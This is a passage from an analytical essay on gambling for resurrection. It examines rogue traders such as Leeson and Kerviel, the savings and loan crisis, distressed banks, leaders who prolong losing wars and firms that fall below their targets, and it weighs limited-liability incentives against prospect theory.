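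The earthquake in Kobe on 17 January 1995 upset both kinds of bet. The Nikkei was at 19,350 that day, and most of his options needed it to stay roughly between 18,500 and 20,000. On 20 January he bought 10,814 futures contracts. On the next trading day the index fell by 1,000 points. By 27 January he held 27,158 contracts, and by 22 February almost 61,000. Selling futures would have offset some of his losses on the options, but he bought them, so a further fall would add to his losses on both.

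The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that at one point in early February Leeson had recovered everything he had lost since New Year. He kept gambling, and the markets turned against him again. Davis (1995), in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss*, cites the inquiry's figures, which show that he lost £547 million in the last three weeks, including £144 million on one day. The cost of closing the positions raised the total loss to £927 million, against capital of about £350 million. If Barings had discovered the £208 million loss at the end of 1994, it might have survived.

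### Why he kept betting

Brown and Steenbeek tested whether Leeson raised his stakes as he lost. Between late January and late February 1995, his position grew as his cumulative losses grew, and he made modest sales only when he was ahead. In the months before the collapse, the exchange's total trading volume in Nikkei futures rose after days on which Leeson's bets would have lost money, but not after days on which they would have gained. They found no such pattern in Japanese government bond futures, which he was also trading.

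The first result is weaker than it looks because larger positions also lose more in a falling market. A trader who kept buying for any reason would have shown larger losses alongside larger positions. The test covers about a month of one man's trading. It establishes that he raised his stakes while losing, which the inquiries had already found, but not that the losses caused him to.

The London inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that Leeson had declined to cooperate (Hansard, 1995). His personal incentives are clearer. Outlook's *Lessons From Leeson*, drawing on the Singapore inspectors' report, gives his bonus for 1993 as £115,000 and the one planned for 1994 as £450,000. According to The Herald, the governor of the Bank of England said there was no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally from the hidden dealing, but the false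 profits supported his reputation and his claim to a bonus.

If Leeson had confessed at the end of 1993, when he was £23 million down, he would almost certainly have lost his job and could have been prosecuted for the false records. He was eventually sentenced to six and a half years in prison. The bank's loss had by then grown 36-fold, but his punishment could not have grown in proportion. His liability was limited, like that of the insolvent bank in the earlier calculation. He also faced a threshold, because winning back half the money would still have left a loss to explain, and he was running out of time. In January 1995 the auditors found a gap of ¥7.7 billion in the accounts, which he covered with forged papers.

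Mistaken beliefs probably contributed. Leeson thought his buying could push prices up. Brown and Steenbeek found that Nikkei futures traded on average only 0.7 index points higher in Singapore than in Osaka in the weeks after the earthquake. His buying could have had a larger effect on both markets, since other traders would have carried a price rise from one to the other. But he failed to hold up the Japanese stock market, if that was his aim.

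Prospect theory also fits Leeson's record, since his loss was on paper and still seemed recoverable. But it adds little to the other explanations, and it doesn't easily explain why he began gambling again within days of breaking even in July 1993. Someone who gambles only because he is behind should stop once he breaks even.

Jérôme Kerviel's case is even harder to explain by losses, because he built his most dangerous position when he was ahead. Société Générale's internal investigation found that his hidden positions were more than €2 billion down at the end of June 2007 but about €1.4 billion up by the end of the year. He then bought roughly €49 billion of share-index futures in less than three weeks of January 2008. The bank lost €6.4 billion on that position, most of it in closing the futures. Perhaps the recovery had convinced him of his skill, or perhaps a profit far too large for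 his official trading was hard to disclose, just as a loss would have been. According to the CFA Institute, Kerviel claimed that the bank knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. His managers denied it.

### Sixty disasters

*Prospect Theory predictions in the field* (Abdel-khalik, 2014) collects 60 cases of risk-seekers who together lost more than $140 billion, an average of $2.33 billion each. All were young men, and almost all had doubled their bets after losing. Abdel-khalik considers the cases consistent with prospect theory but says they are not systematic enough for the usual statistical methods.

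In the earlier example of 1,000 losing traders, newspapers reported only gambles that failed, and this collection also leaves out those that succeeded. It would look much the same whether gambling after losses was common or very rare. It also favours cases of doubling, since few people can lose a billion dollars without raising their stakes. One exception, described in Krawiec's *Accounting for Greed* (2000), is Toshihide Iguchi of Daiwa Bank, who made only low-risk trades in US government bonds but hid his losses for nearly eleven years. They reached $1.1 billion, or about $100 million a year. Krawiec distinguishes between evading a limit on risk and evading a limit on losses. Leeson did both, while Iguchi mainly evaded the limit on losses.

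A better sample would include traders who stopped and traders who recovered. In *Double or Nothing*, Brown, Gallagher and colleagues (2004) examined the holdings and trades of equity funds that hadn't been selected because they collapsed, and found signs of doubling in some. This suggests that the practice isn't confined to famous failures. But fund managers who buy more of a falling share may simply think it has become cheap.

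### The savings and loan crisis

The standard account of the American thrift crisis begins with owners who had little left to lose. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's history of the crisis, 415 savings and loan associations with $220 billion of assets were insolvent at the end of 1982, excluding intangible assets. Congress had raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980, and in 1982 it let thrifts lend much more for commercial property. Regulators also lowered the amount of capital that owners had to hold. An insolvent thrift could therefore offer high interest rates, attract insured deposits from anywhere in the country and put the money into speculative building. The industry's assets grew by 56% between 1982 and 1985.

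When property prices fell, especially in Texas, the insurer bore the losses. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the same agency later estimated that the crisis cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

The best evidence that owners' incentives mattered comes from comparing thrifts that had shareholders with mutuals, which belonged to their depositors and had no shareholders to collect the profit from a successful gamble. Benjamin Esty found in 1997 that thrifts with shareholders had more variable profits than mutuals, and that mutuals took more risk after converting to share ownership. Limited liability would explain this, whereas a psychological response to losses should have affected the managers of both kinds of thrift. The comparison isn't perfect, because some mutuals may have converted in order to expand into riskier business that their managers had already planned.

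George Akerlof and Paul Romer argued in 1993 that much of what looked like gambling was looting. An owner who can take money out of a thrift as dividends, salaries or loans to associates only needs its investments to look profitable until he has been paid. An owner who gambles for resurrection, by contrast, profits only if the thrift recovers. Either motive can lead a thrift to make reckless loans, so the size of the final bill doesn't show how much gambling there was.

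Some thrifts gambled without changing anything. They had lent at low fixed rates before interest rates rose, so holding on to their old mortgages was a bet that rates would fall. Rates did fall after 1982, and some of them recovered. They were lucky, but their owners had not responded to losses by looking for new risks.

### Distressed banks that became cautious

In 2004 Xavier Freixas, Jean-Charles Rochet and Bruno Parigi called gambling for resurrection typical of banks in distress. Ben-David and colleagues describe this view as prevalent in banking research. They tested it on American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, in a study first issued in 2019 and last revised in December 2025.

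A distressed bank that wanted to gamble would make more loans, raise its deposit rates to attract funds, and avoid issuing shares, since new capital would mainly protect its creditors. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks instead slowed the growth of their assets and loans, lowered their deposit rates and issued new equity. The banks also cut dividends, which is evidence against looting too. A later version of the work, *Distressed Banks, Debt Overhang, and Regulation* (2019), reports that they also reduced their branches and staff, and that observable measures of risk fell.

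Banks cut their borrowing to a similar extent in both periods, although capital rules and their enforcement differed greatly. Ben-David and colleagues infer that something besides formal regulation makes managers cautious. It could be one of the pressures described in the first section, such as a valuable franchise or nervous depositors, or informal pressure from supervisors, which would look the same in a bank's accounts.

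However, a bank whose depositors are leaving has to shrink even if its managers would rather gamble. Issuing shares is better evidence that a bank did not want to gamble, because existing owners who wanted to gamble at creditors' expense would resist it, though a supervisor may still have insisted.

The result is also about the average bank, as Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz state in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020). Suppose 90 banks out of 100 cut their risk by 10% and the other ten raise theirs by 50%. Average risk falls by 4%, but those ten may still cause most of the losses. The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that distressed banks typically gamble, but much weaker evidence that such gambling is harmless or rare.

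Matyska (2024), in *Probability Overweighting or Underweighting?*, used the market prices of 39 large American banks that the government recapitalized after 2008. From an equation for the returns that investors require, she estimated how much weight the prices gave to unlikely losses. They gave such losses too much weight while the banks were in distress and too little after the rescue. Prospect theory predicts that people overweight small chances of loss, which here would encourage caution. The change after the rescue fits limited liability better, since investors who expect the state to cover a disaster have less reason to worry about one. But Matyska's estimates combine the perceptions of banks, investors and regulators, so they cannot show that a bank's managers changed their attitude to risk.

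### Lenders that took more risk

Several studies do find gambling. Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar examined the loans of New Century Financial, a large American subprime lender that went bankrupt in 2007. When interest rates rose in 2004, its existing loans lost value. It responded by issuing many interest-only mortgages, whose borrowers repaid none of the debt in the early years. These loans were riskier than its earlier ones, and their returns depended more on rising house prices.

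This study compares the lender with its own earlier behaviour, so it avoids confusing a lender that was always reckless with one that became reckless. New Century also had no insured deposits, so deposit insurance isn't necessary for this kind of gamble. But there are other possible explanations. Borrowers may have wanted lower initial payments as rates rose, and the managers may have sincerely expected house prices to keep rising. Like Leeson, New Century attracted attention because it failed.

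Iceland's three large banks failed within days of one another in October 2008. Friðrik Már Baldursson and Richard Portes argued in 2013 that the banks had been gambling for resurrection. As funding became scarce and share prices fell, the banks bought their own shares and lent money to investors who bought more, often with little security besides the shares. A further fall in the share price would therefore cause losses on both the shares and the loans. The banks also lent heavily to companies connected with their main owners. Those loans may have been attempts to save the banks, but they also helped the owners, so they may have been closer to looting.

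A bank can gamble less visibly by reducing its protection against rising interest rates. Long-term bonds lose value when rates rise, and a bank that holds them can protect itself with a hedge, a contract that pays out in that case. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 prompted Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru to examine how American banks used these hedges as rates rose in 2022. Most had no substantial hedges. Among those that did, the banks whose funding was most likely to be withdrawn tended to reduce them. Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 but only 0.4% a year later.

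Selling a hedge that had risen in value let a bank record a profit immediately but left it exposed to further rises in interest rates. If rates fell, shareholders would gain, and if they rose far enough, the deposit insurer and uninsured depositors would bear much of the loss. Limited liability could therefore explain such a sale. A sincere forecast could also explain it, since managers at Silicon Valley Bank had begun to worry more about falling rates than rising ones, and so could the desire to report a profit, even without the other two motives.

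A bank can cancel a hedge without making new loans, so the loan growth figures that are evidence against gambling in the earlier periods would not show it. The two results are also compatible because a bank with fragile funding may not yet be in distress, and its managers may behave differently once supervisors are watching.

The most convincing contrary evidence comes from the euro area. Itamar Drechsler and colleagues reported in 2016 that during the debt crisis, weakly capitalized banks borrowed more from the European Central Bank than strong ones, offered riskier collateral and bought more of the debt of troubled governments. The study compared weak banks with strong ones instead of selecting banks that had failed. A shortage of cash could explain why weak banks borrowed more, but not why they used the money to buy risky bonds. Governments may have pressed their own banks to buy their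 debt, which would explain part of the pattern without relying on limited liability.

### Owners, managers and traders

The owners of a failing bank can lose no more than their shares, and many also own shares in other companies. Its managers may have most of their income and reputation tied to the bank, so its survival matters more to them than to diversified shareholders. This would explain why distressed banks become cautious even when their owners would profit from a gamble. According to the table of rival explanations, a manager with a career to save should take less risk if she expects the bank to survive, while an owner whose losses fall on others may take more.

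A manager's interests change if she expects to be dismissed for a loss she has not yet disclosed. At Barings, a senior executive had taken over after a loss of £11 million led to his predecessor's departure, and the Singapore inspectors conjectured that he therefore had an interest in concealing Leeson's much larger losses. Barings' managers said they had not known about the hidden account, and the London inquiry blamed confusion and a failure of controls. Edward Kane and Kimberly DeTrask went further than the inspectors in 1999, suggesting that the managers might have known and let Leeson raise his bets because they saw no other hope of avoiding disaster. The managers would then have been gambling for resurrection too, but this remains speculation.

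Managers also have a reason to leave a trader alone before a loss comes to light. Krawiec argues that managers share in the profits of traders who exceed their risk limits, and that firms supervise their star traders less. A trader who doubles his bets can easily become a star, because the strategy produces steady profits until it fails. She concludes that managers knowingly tolerate some rogue trading, though she offers this as a theory to be tested.

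Standard risk limits may not help much. A common one caps value at risk, the loss that a position should exceed only on a small share of days, perhaps one in a hundred. Value at risk does not measure how large the losses on those days could be. In *Curbing rogue behaviour*, Brigo and Armstrong found that limiting either value at risk or the average of the worst outcomes is not enough to restrain a trader with an S-shaped utility curve.

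Whether a trader's loss is hidden may matter more than its size. A distressed bank has usually already reported its losses, so its managers can cut costs, raise capital and recover slowly without admitting anything new. Leeson could not close his positions without revealing the account, and no small improvement would have saved him. If traders like him gamble to avoid the consequences of confessing, letting them report a loss early without automatic dismissal should reduce such gambles. If they gamble because each further loss hurts less than the one before, this policy would help only to the extent that reporting the loss led them to accept it.

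## Leaders in losing wars

A head of state who is losing a war has a problem like Leeson's, because settling means admitting defeat to people who may remove, imprison or kill him. Some political scientists attribute the decision to fight on to these personal risks, and others to the psychology of loss.

### What defeat costs a leader

Suppose the public judges a president by how his war ends, as in the model by Downs and Rocke, and he is certain to lose office if he settles today on poor terms. If he fights on, he has a 10% chance of a result good enough to keep him in office and a 90% chance of a much worse defeat that also removes him. If he cares only about staying in power, he will fight on, even if the chance of success is only 1%. He has a form of limited liability, because others bear the extra deaths and lost territory. But if the public would forgive a small defeat one time in five,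 he would do better to settle. His choice depends on how much more likely he is to keep office after a small defeat than after a large one.

On this reasoning, democratic leaders should be especially reluctant to settle, since voters can easily vote them out for even a small defeat. Hein Goemans reached a different conclusion in *War and Punishment* (2000) by asking what happens to leaders after they lose office. He argued that democracies and autocracies tend to abandon losing wars, while mixed regimes gamble for resurrection. Mixed regimes exclude much of the population from power but cannot fully suppress opposition.

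A numerical example shows why. Suppose a leader's loss is 0 for keeping office, 30 for retiring peacefully, and 100 for exile, prison or death. The leader can accept a moderate defeat now or fight on, with a 20% chance of keeping office and an 80% chance of a disastrous defeat. Assume that a disastrous defeat leads to exile, prison or death in any country, perhaps because the enemy occupies it.

| Regime | Leader's fate after a moderate defeat | Cost of settling | Expected cost of fighting on |
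|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Peaceful retirement | 30 | 80 |
| Autocracy | Stays in office by suppressing opponents | 0 | 80 |
| Mixed | Exile, prison or death | 100 | 80 |

Only the leader of the mixed regime fights on. But the democrat's choice depends heavily on her assumed fate after a disastrous defeat. If she could still retire peacefully, fighting on would have an expected loss of only 24, and she would gamble too.

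Leaders' fates vary greatly with how they lose office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) compared leaders who left under their country's normal rules with those removed by force or the threat of it, usually in a coup. About 8% of the first group suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of the second. These figures cover departures in peace as well as war, so they show how much a leader has to fear from a coup but not how often a moderate defeat leads to one. Goemans expected defeat to make coups more likely, partly because officers who fought badly can save their careers by seizing power before anyone reforms the army.

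### Leaders below a reference point

Prospect theory attracted scholars of international relations because it seemed to explain decisions that looked senseless. *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (McDermott, 1998) applied it to American presidents and summed up its prediction about losses with the adage "desperate people do desperate things". McDermott argues that a leader's appetite for risk depends more on the situation than on personality, so the same president can be bold in one crisis and cautious in another.

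One of her cases is Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in April 1980. Iranian militants had held them for more than five months, negotiations had failed, and Carter's popularity was falling. Eight American servicemen died in the desert, and the mission freed no hostages. A president who still measured his position against the one he held before the crisis would have seen a large loss. But Carter also faced an election in November, and a leader who expects to lose an election has reason to take a gamble with poor odds, however he feels about losses.

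Jack Levy argued in the 1990s that when one state takes territory from another, the winner soon sees the land as its own, while the loser still sees it as stolen. Each then regards giving up the territory as a loss, so both may take large risks over it. In the experiments on reference points, people adapted faster to gains than to losses, which partly supports his argument. Jeffrey Taliaferro argued in *Balancing Risks* (2004) that great powers start risky interventions in distant regions, and persist with failing ones, mainly to avoid losing power or status.

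Historical cases often fit both explanations. Nicias, an Athenian general, had opposed the expedition against Syracuse in Sicily, but when the campaign was failing in 413 BC, he refused a fellow commander's proposal to withdraw. The Strategy Bridge's *Prospect Theory and the Problem of Strategy* treats his refusal as a classic prediction of prospect theory. But Thucydides, the main source for the campaign, reports that Nicias expected the Athenians to put him on trial if he came home without their permission, and preferred to risk being killed by the enemy. Nicias also believed that Syracuse was running out of money. He delayed too long, and the Syracusans destroyed his army and executed him.

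### Germany's last gambles

Germany's leaders took two enormous risks in the First World War, and they left unusually good records of what they expected.

The first was unrestricted submarine warfare, in which German submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. In December 1916 Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, argued in a memorandum that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to seek peace within five months. He accepted that the United States might enter the war but thought Britain would give in before American troops could make a difference. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, doubted this. When the leaders met on 9 January 1917, he called the campaign the "last card", but he gave way to the army and navy.

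The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April. Over the first six months, the submarines sank an average of more than 600,000 tons a month, roughly what Holtzendorff had promised. Britain organized its merchant ships into protected convoys, managed its food supplies more tightly and kept fighting.

Bethmann thought the plan was a long shot, while the navy thought it would almost certainly work. If Holtzendorff believed his own figures, he could have recommended it without any special attitude to losses or fear of punishment. He was wrong about how Britain would respond.

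The second gamble was the spring offensive of 1918. Russia had left the war, which let Germany move troops to the western front. General Erich Ludendorff, who by then dominated German strategy with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, wanted to defeat the British and French before the Americans arrived in strength. The attack began on 21 March. It advanced up to 40 miles, farther than any attack in the west since 1914, but it didn't break the Allied armies, and Germany suffered about 240,000 casualties in just over two weeks. About 300,000 American soldiers were in France when the attack began, and more than a million were there by August.

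Ludendorff seems to have knowingly accepted a large risk of national catastrophe. Prince Max of Baden, who later became chancellor, recalled asking him in February what would happen if the offensive failed. Ludendorff replied that Germany would then just have to perish. Max recounted the exchange in his memoirs, so the wording may not be exact.

Goemans argues that German leaders made such choices because they feared revolution at home. Germany was a mixed regime. All adult men could vote for the national parliament, but the chancellor answered to the Kaiser, and Prussia, by far the largest state, gave richer taxpayers more voting power. Conservatives worried that a peace without gains would discredit this system and lead to revolution. On Goemans's account, the leaders needed territory and payments from the enemy to justify their people's sacrifices, so they could not simply lower their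 demands as their prospects worsened. The threat of revolution became more concrete in January 1918, when hundreds of thousands of workers went on strike for peace and voting reform.

The end of the war partly supports this account. On 29 September 1918 Hindenburg and Ludendorff told the Kaiser that Germany needed an armistice immediately. They wanted a new government based on the parliamentary parties to ask for it, which would let others take the blame. The Kaiser spent the rest of his life in exile. Ludendorff fled to Sweden for only a few months, and in 1925 German voters elected Hindenburg president. The two men who had insisted on the offensive suffered little lasting punishment, though they could not have known this in March 1918.

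Prospect theory can explain the gambles too, but only with a suitable reference point. In January 1917 Germany occupied Belgium, much of northern France and large areas of eastern Europe. It was ahead compared with its 1914 borders, but behind compared with the quick victory that many Germans had expected or the gains that its leaders wanted. By March 1918 it was even further ahead of its 1914 position, because the treaty of Brest-Litovsk had just forced Russia to give up vast territories. According to the theory, leaders who measured themselves against 1914 should have become cautious. An analyst who already knows that they attacked can make the theory fit by choosing victory as their reference point.

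A third explanation is that Germany was running out of time. Allied ships were blockading it, its own allies were weakening and American troops were on the way, so staying on the defensive also meant decline. If no tolerable peace was available, attacking in March might have been better than attacking in August, even for a ruler who cared only about his country. But Germany's leaders refused to commit to restoring Belgium's independence, which counts against the idea that they had run out of alternatives, though Britain and France might not have accepted such an offer.

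### Do mixed regimes fight on?

The German case helped Goemans develop his theory, so it cannot be an independent test. In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) used 77 wars between states to test the prediction that wars last longer when the losing side is a partial democracy. He controlled for terrain, military strategy, the balance of power and several other influences. Losing partial democracies behaved almost exactly like losing autocracies. Wars ended sooner when the loser was more democratic, so Goemans was right about democracies but apparently wrong that partial democracies differ from autocracies.

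Even the result for democracies is ambiguous. Many of the democratic losers were European countries that Germany conquered in the Second World War. Their wars were short because their armies collapsed, so the length of those wars is not evidence of their leaders' willingness to settle. Researchers also have to identify the loser by how the war ended. If a leader gambled and won, the data list the enemy as the loser, so the records of losers leave out successful gambles.

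Weisiger emphasizes a different reason for long wars. A state that fears decline may fight on because it expects its enemy to grow stronger and then break any agreement. He estimated that the median war lasted less than two months if the balance of power had barely shifted beforehand, but about half a year if it had shifted sharply. German leaders had worried about Russia's growing strength before 1914, so part of their stubbornness may have come from distrust of any settlement. Such distrust would give even a leader with a secure job a reason to keep fighting.

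Most wars end without a last desperate gamble. The median war between states lasts about four months, and one side fought until it could no longer resist in only 28 of 103 wars. Some of the other 75 were draws, and some losers may have gambled before settling, but many leaders accept defeat while they still have an army.

Some losing leaders make peace to protect themselves. In 1859 the Austrian emperor Franz Joseph gave up Lombardy after a few months of fighting against France and Sardinia-Piedmont. He reigned for another 57 years, as one would expect from Goemans's account of autocracies. Weisiger notes that Saddam Hussein accepted humiliating terms in 1991 partly because he needed his forces to put down a revolt at home, and that Emperor Hirohito ended Japan's resistance in 1945 partly to preserve the monarchy. Both had suffered huge losses, but what they still had gave them a reason to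 stop fighting, and both kept their positions.

Other people can also end a war early, even if its leader has strong personal reasons to gamble on continuing it. Soldiers may refuse to fight, as Idi Amin's army did when Tanzania invaded Uganda in 1979, and colleagues may replace the leader with someone willing to negotiate.

### Telling fear of punishment from the psychology of loss

A change of leader offers one test of whether personal incentives explain these risks, because the country's losses stay the same while the new leader has less to answer for. Alyssa Prorok studied government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Leaders who bore responsibility for the war were less likely than other leaders to end it or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in an extreme outcome, such as total defeat. They were also more likely to be punished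 if the war went badly, as the personal-incentives explanation requires.

*Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015) cites Colombia, where peace talks with the FARC rebels began in 2012, shortly after both sides had acquired leaders who were not responsible for the war. The talks produced an agreement in 2016. But the new president, Juan Manuel Santos, had recently been defence minister, so he was not new to the conflict.

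New leaders may also find it psychologically easier to settle, because they have no original decision to justify and may treat the position they inherit as their reference point. But replacing a leader does not always help. Hindenburg and Ludendorff took command in August 1916, two years into the war, and then pushed Germany into both of its gambles.

A better test would change only the personal risk a leader faces. A credible promise of safe retirement would reduce that risk, as an amnesty for early confession would for a rogue trader. Nearly the opposite happened in 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet and governments adopted the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities were much less likely to go into exile after 1998. This suggests that leaders respond to their own legal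 risk, but it does not show that this risk makes them continue losing wars.

To test prospect theory, researchers would need evidence from before the decision of the leader's reference point. Private letters and minutes of meetings could provide it if they showed whether he compared his position with the prewar borders, his war aims or the current front line. Researchers would also need to include leaders who faced losses and stayed cautious. McDermott chose some cases of restraint, but she also argued that extreme and puzzling decisions may be the most useful to study. Cases chosen because they are extreme or puzzling can illustrate the theory without showing how often it is right.

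According to The Strategy Bridge, Thomas Bauer and Ralph Rotte found in 1997 that commanders became less willing to halt an offensive as their casualties rose. That is consistent with losses making commanders take more risks, but the pattern could also arise because longer offensives cause more casualties, and commanders may persist because they think the enemy is about to break.

Experiments on politicians avoid these difficulties. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to keep investing in a failing course of action, and their willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the researchers described the options. Political experience evidently doesn't remove these tendencies. But the choices were hypothetical,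 so the experiment cannot show how much the same tendencies affect the decisions of a leader who expects prison after a defeat.

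## Firms below their targets or close to failure

Most firms that miss their targets are in far less trouble than Leeson or a general who is losing a war. A company that aimed to earn 10% on its assets but earned 7% may stay in business for decades, while another with the same shortfall may be one bad year from bankruptcy. Prospect theory uses a single reference point, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

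### An aspiration level and a survival point

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) reviewed research on how executives think about risk. Managers paid little attention to probabilities. They focused more on the size of a possible loss and on whether they would reach their performance targets. They also distinguished gambling from taking risks, which they thought a good manager could control.

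In 1992 March and Shapira turned these ideas into a model with two reference points. The aspiration level is the performance the firm aims for, and the survival point is the level at which it runs out of resources and fails. Managers in the model attend to one at a time. Those focused on the aspiration level take more risk the further the firm falls below it, because closing a bigger gap takes a bigger success. Those focused on the survival point take less risk as resources shrink, because a smaller loss would be enough to make the firm fail.

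Suppose a firm aims to have 100 and fails at 0. Its result each year follows a bell curve centred on no change, and the manager chooses the standard deviation. When she watches the target, she chooses just enough risk for a 25% chance of reaching it this year. When she watches the survival point, she takes as much risk as she can while keeping the chance of failure to 5%. (Both percentages are only for illustration.)

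| Resources | Standard deviation if she watches the target | Resulting chance of failure | Standard deviation if she watches survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15 | Almost none | 55 |
| 70 | 44 | 6% | 43 |
| 50 | 74 | 25% | 30 |
| 30 | 104 | 39% | 18 |
| 10 | 133 | 47% | 6 |

If she watches whichever point is nearer, the target or survival, she takes more risk as resources fall from 90 towards 50. Just below 50 her attention moves to survival, and the standard deviation drops from about 74 to about 30, then keeps shrinking as resources fall further. But if she gives up on a slow recovery when she has 10 left and looks at the target again, she gambles for resurrection, and the standard deviation jumps from 6 to 133.

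March and Shapira allowed for several rules about when managers shift their attention between aspiration and survival. If researchers don't know which one a manager was focusing on, the model can fit almost any behaviour, much like a reference point chosen after the fact. In *Aspirations or survival*, Ross (2021) avoided this problem by directing people's attention in four randomized studies, and found that focusing on aspirations and focusing on survival had opposite effects on risk-taking. In *The Liability of Leading*, Boyle and Shapira (2012) studied champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and concluded that leaders focused on their aspiration point, while contestants who were behind switched between aspiration and survival.

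### Other accounts of firms in trouble

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that a threat makes organizations rigid. People take in less information, control passes to a few people at the top, and the organization falls back on familiar responses. Managers in this state tend to be cautious because they don't come up with risky new plans. But familiar behaviour isn't always safe, and the thrifts that held on to their old fixed-rate mortgages while interest rates rose were rigid and badly exposed. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, complain that much later research has strayed from the theory's assumptions, and ask which kinds of threat produce rigidity.

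Lola Lopes proposed in 1987 that risk-taking depends on a lasting disposition and an immediate need. Some people mainly want security and others a chance at a large gain, but both also have an aspiration level that depends on their circumstances. For example, a cautious manager might have to repay $5 million by June when her safe plan will raise only $3 million. She is disposed to choose the safe plan, but her need to repay the debt favours a gamble. Lopes's theory predicts that people in this position will choose inconsistently and pick the safe option more often than prospect theory implies.

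In 2012 XiaoTian Wang and Joseph Johnson proposed three reference points: a minimum requirement, the status quo and a goal. In their theory, the minimum matters most, then the goal, then the status quo. Suppose a firm has 50, needs 20 to survive and wants 80. It should accept a coin toss to win or lose 30, which could take it to its goal and cannot take it below its minimum. It should refuse a toss for 40, which could leave it with 10. If it has fallen to 15, it should accept a toss for 10, because winning would bring it back above the minimum. An agent with the median parameters from 1992, using the status quo as its reference point, would refuse all three tosses.

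### Bowman's paradox

In 1980 Edward Bowman found in company accounts that, within most industries, firms with higher average profits had steadier profits. Investors usually expect the opposite, a higher return for taking more risk. Bowman later suggested that troubled firms might be taking more risk, as prospect theory predicts. In 1988 Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas reported that firms below their industry's typical return did seem to seek risk.

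The same pattern can appear when no firm responds to losses. Suppose every firm has an 80% chance each year of earning 10% and a 20% chance of losing 30%. After five years, about a third of the firms have had no bad years and have averaged 10% with no variation. Firms with one bad year have averaged 2% with a standard deviation of 16 points, and firms with two have averaged −6% with a standard deviation of about 20. A researcher would conclude that unprofitable firms take more risk, though all the firms faced the same odds.

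This happens because the occasional bad year is much further from the average than a good one. Joachim Henkel showed in 2009 that these lopsided returns explained most of the negative relationship in real company data. Bad management may explain some of the rest, because it can make profits both lower and less steady. Bowman's paradox is therefore poor evidence that losing makes firms take more risks.

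### What firms do after a bad year

A better test looks at decisions that follow a bad result. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, found only six earlier studies of how performance below target affected a firm's risk-taking. Four suggested that firms took more risk as performance worsened, and two suggested that they took less. One of the four, by Miller and Chen (2004), tested March and Shapira's model. Risk rose as performance fell among weak, middling and strong performers alike. This supports the model's prediction about aspiration levels, but there was no sign of the caution it predicts near the survival point.

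Audia and Greve suspected that the answer depended on size, since a large firm can survive many bad years. In the numerical example, a firm with 30 left that could borrow enough to survive until it reached −100 would still be closer to its target than to failure. It would choose a standard deviation of 104, compared with 18 for the first firm, and its chance of failing would be only 11%.

They followed 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. Expanding a shipyard was risky because demand fluctuated, the equipment was specialized and the firms guaranteed lifetime employment. By their estimates, when return on equity fell a further ten percentage points below its usual level, the smallest firm, with 538 workers, ended the year with about 7% less machinery than it would otherwise have had, and the largest, with 78,104, had about 30% more. The effect switched from less machinery to more at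 roughly 1,600 workers. For a broader measure of expansion, the switch came at about 6,600, and in some versions of that analysis large firms did not respond at all.

The study has only 178 yearly observations, and the figure for the largest firm describes Mitsubishi alone. But it controls for cash flow, so the small firms' caution was probably not just due to a shortage of money. The results also conflict with the usual account of gambling for resurrection. Limited liability should have had the strongest effect on the small firms, but the firms that took more risks were the ones that could afford to lose.

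New businesses in Sweden behaved differently. In *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival*, Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2016) followed 14,760 professional-services firms for up to eight years. Most of the firms began with fewer than two employees. Owners whose firms were close to failure were more likely to try to grow than to close, especially as the firms got older. Larger firms in danger were less likely to close but also less likely to seek growth. This growth is weak evidence of desperation, because a consultant who hires an assistant risks much less than a shipbuilder who adds a dock, and she may be hiring because she has found a client.

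Reviews that pool many studies have not settled the matter. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) combined 263 estimates from 156 studies of how firms respond to results above or below target. The average effects were small and differed in direction, from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the kind of target, response and firm. *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, 2021) covered 113 studies and also attributed the conflicting results to such differences. A third review, *Unfinished business* (2023), used 205 studies and found that managers' experience and expertise affected how firms responded below target, while pay and incentives mattered above it. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that bonuses and stock options make managers bolder when a firm is behind. But all three reviews count research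 spending and reorganizations alongside risk-taking, and few of those are gambles in the ordinary sense.

### Wanting to take a risk and being able to

A firm may want to gamble but lack the money to do so. Ref, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Motivation and Ability*, argue that as a firm falls further below its target, its managers generally become more motivated to take risks but less able to, so firms take the most risk when they are moderately below target.

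Ref and colleagues' experiments measured motivation alone. In one, 200 people with management experience decided how much of an imaginary firm's money to put into a risky initiative. Every firm had $300,000, but the targets ranged from $315,000 to $800,000. People risked more when the target was higher. Since the firms were equally rich, a shortage of resources cannot explain the difference, though participants may have assumed that a manager who missed her target would suffer for it. Another experiment varied both the shortfall and the firm's resources. People risked 24% of the money when the firm was 10% below target and 36% when it was 50% below, and the amount of money the firm had left made no significant difference on average.

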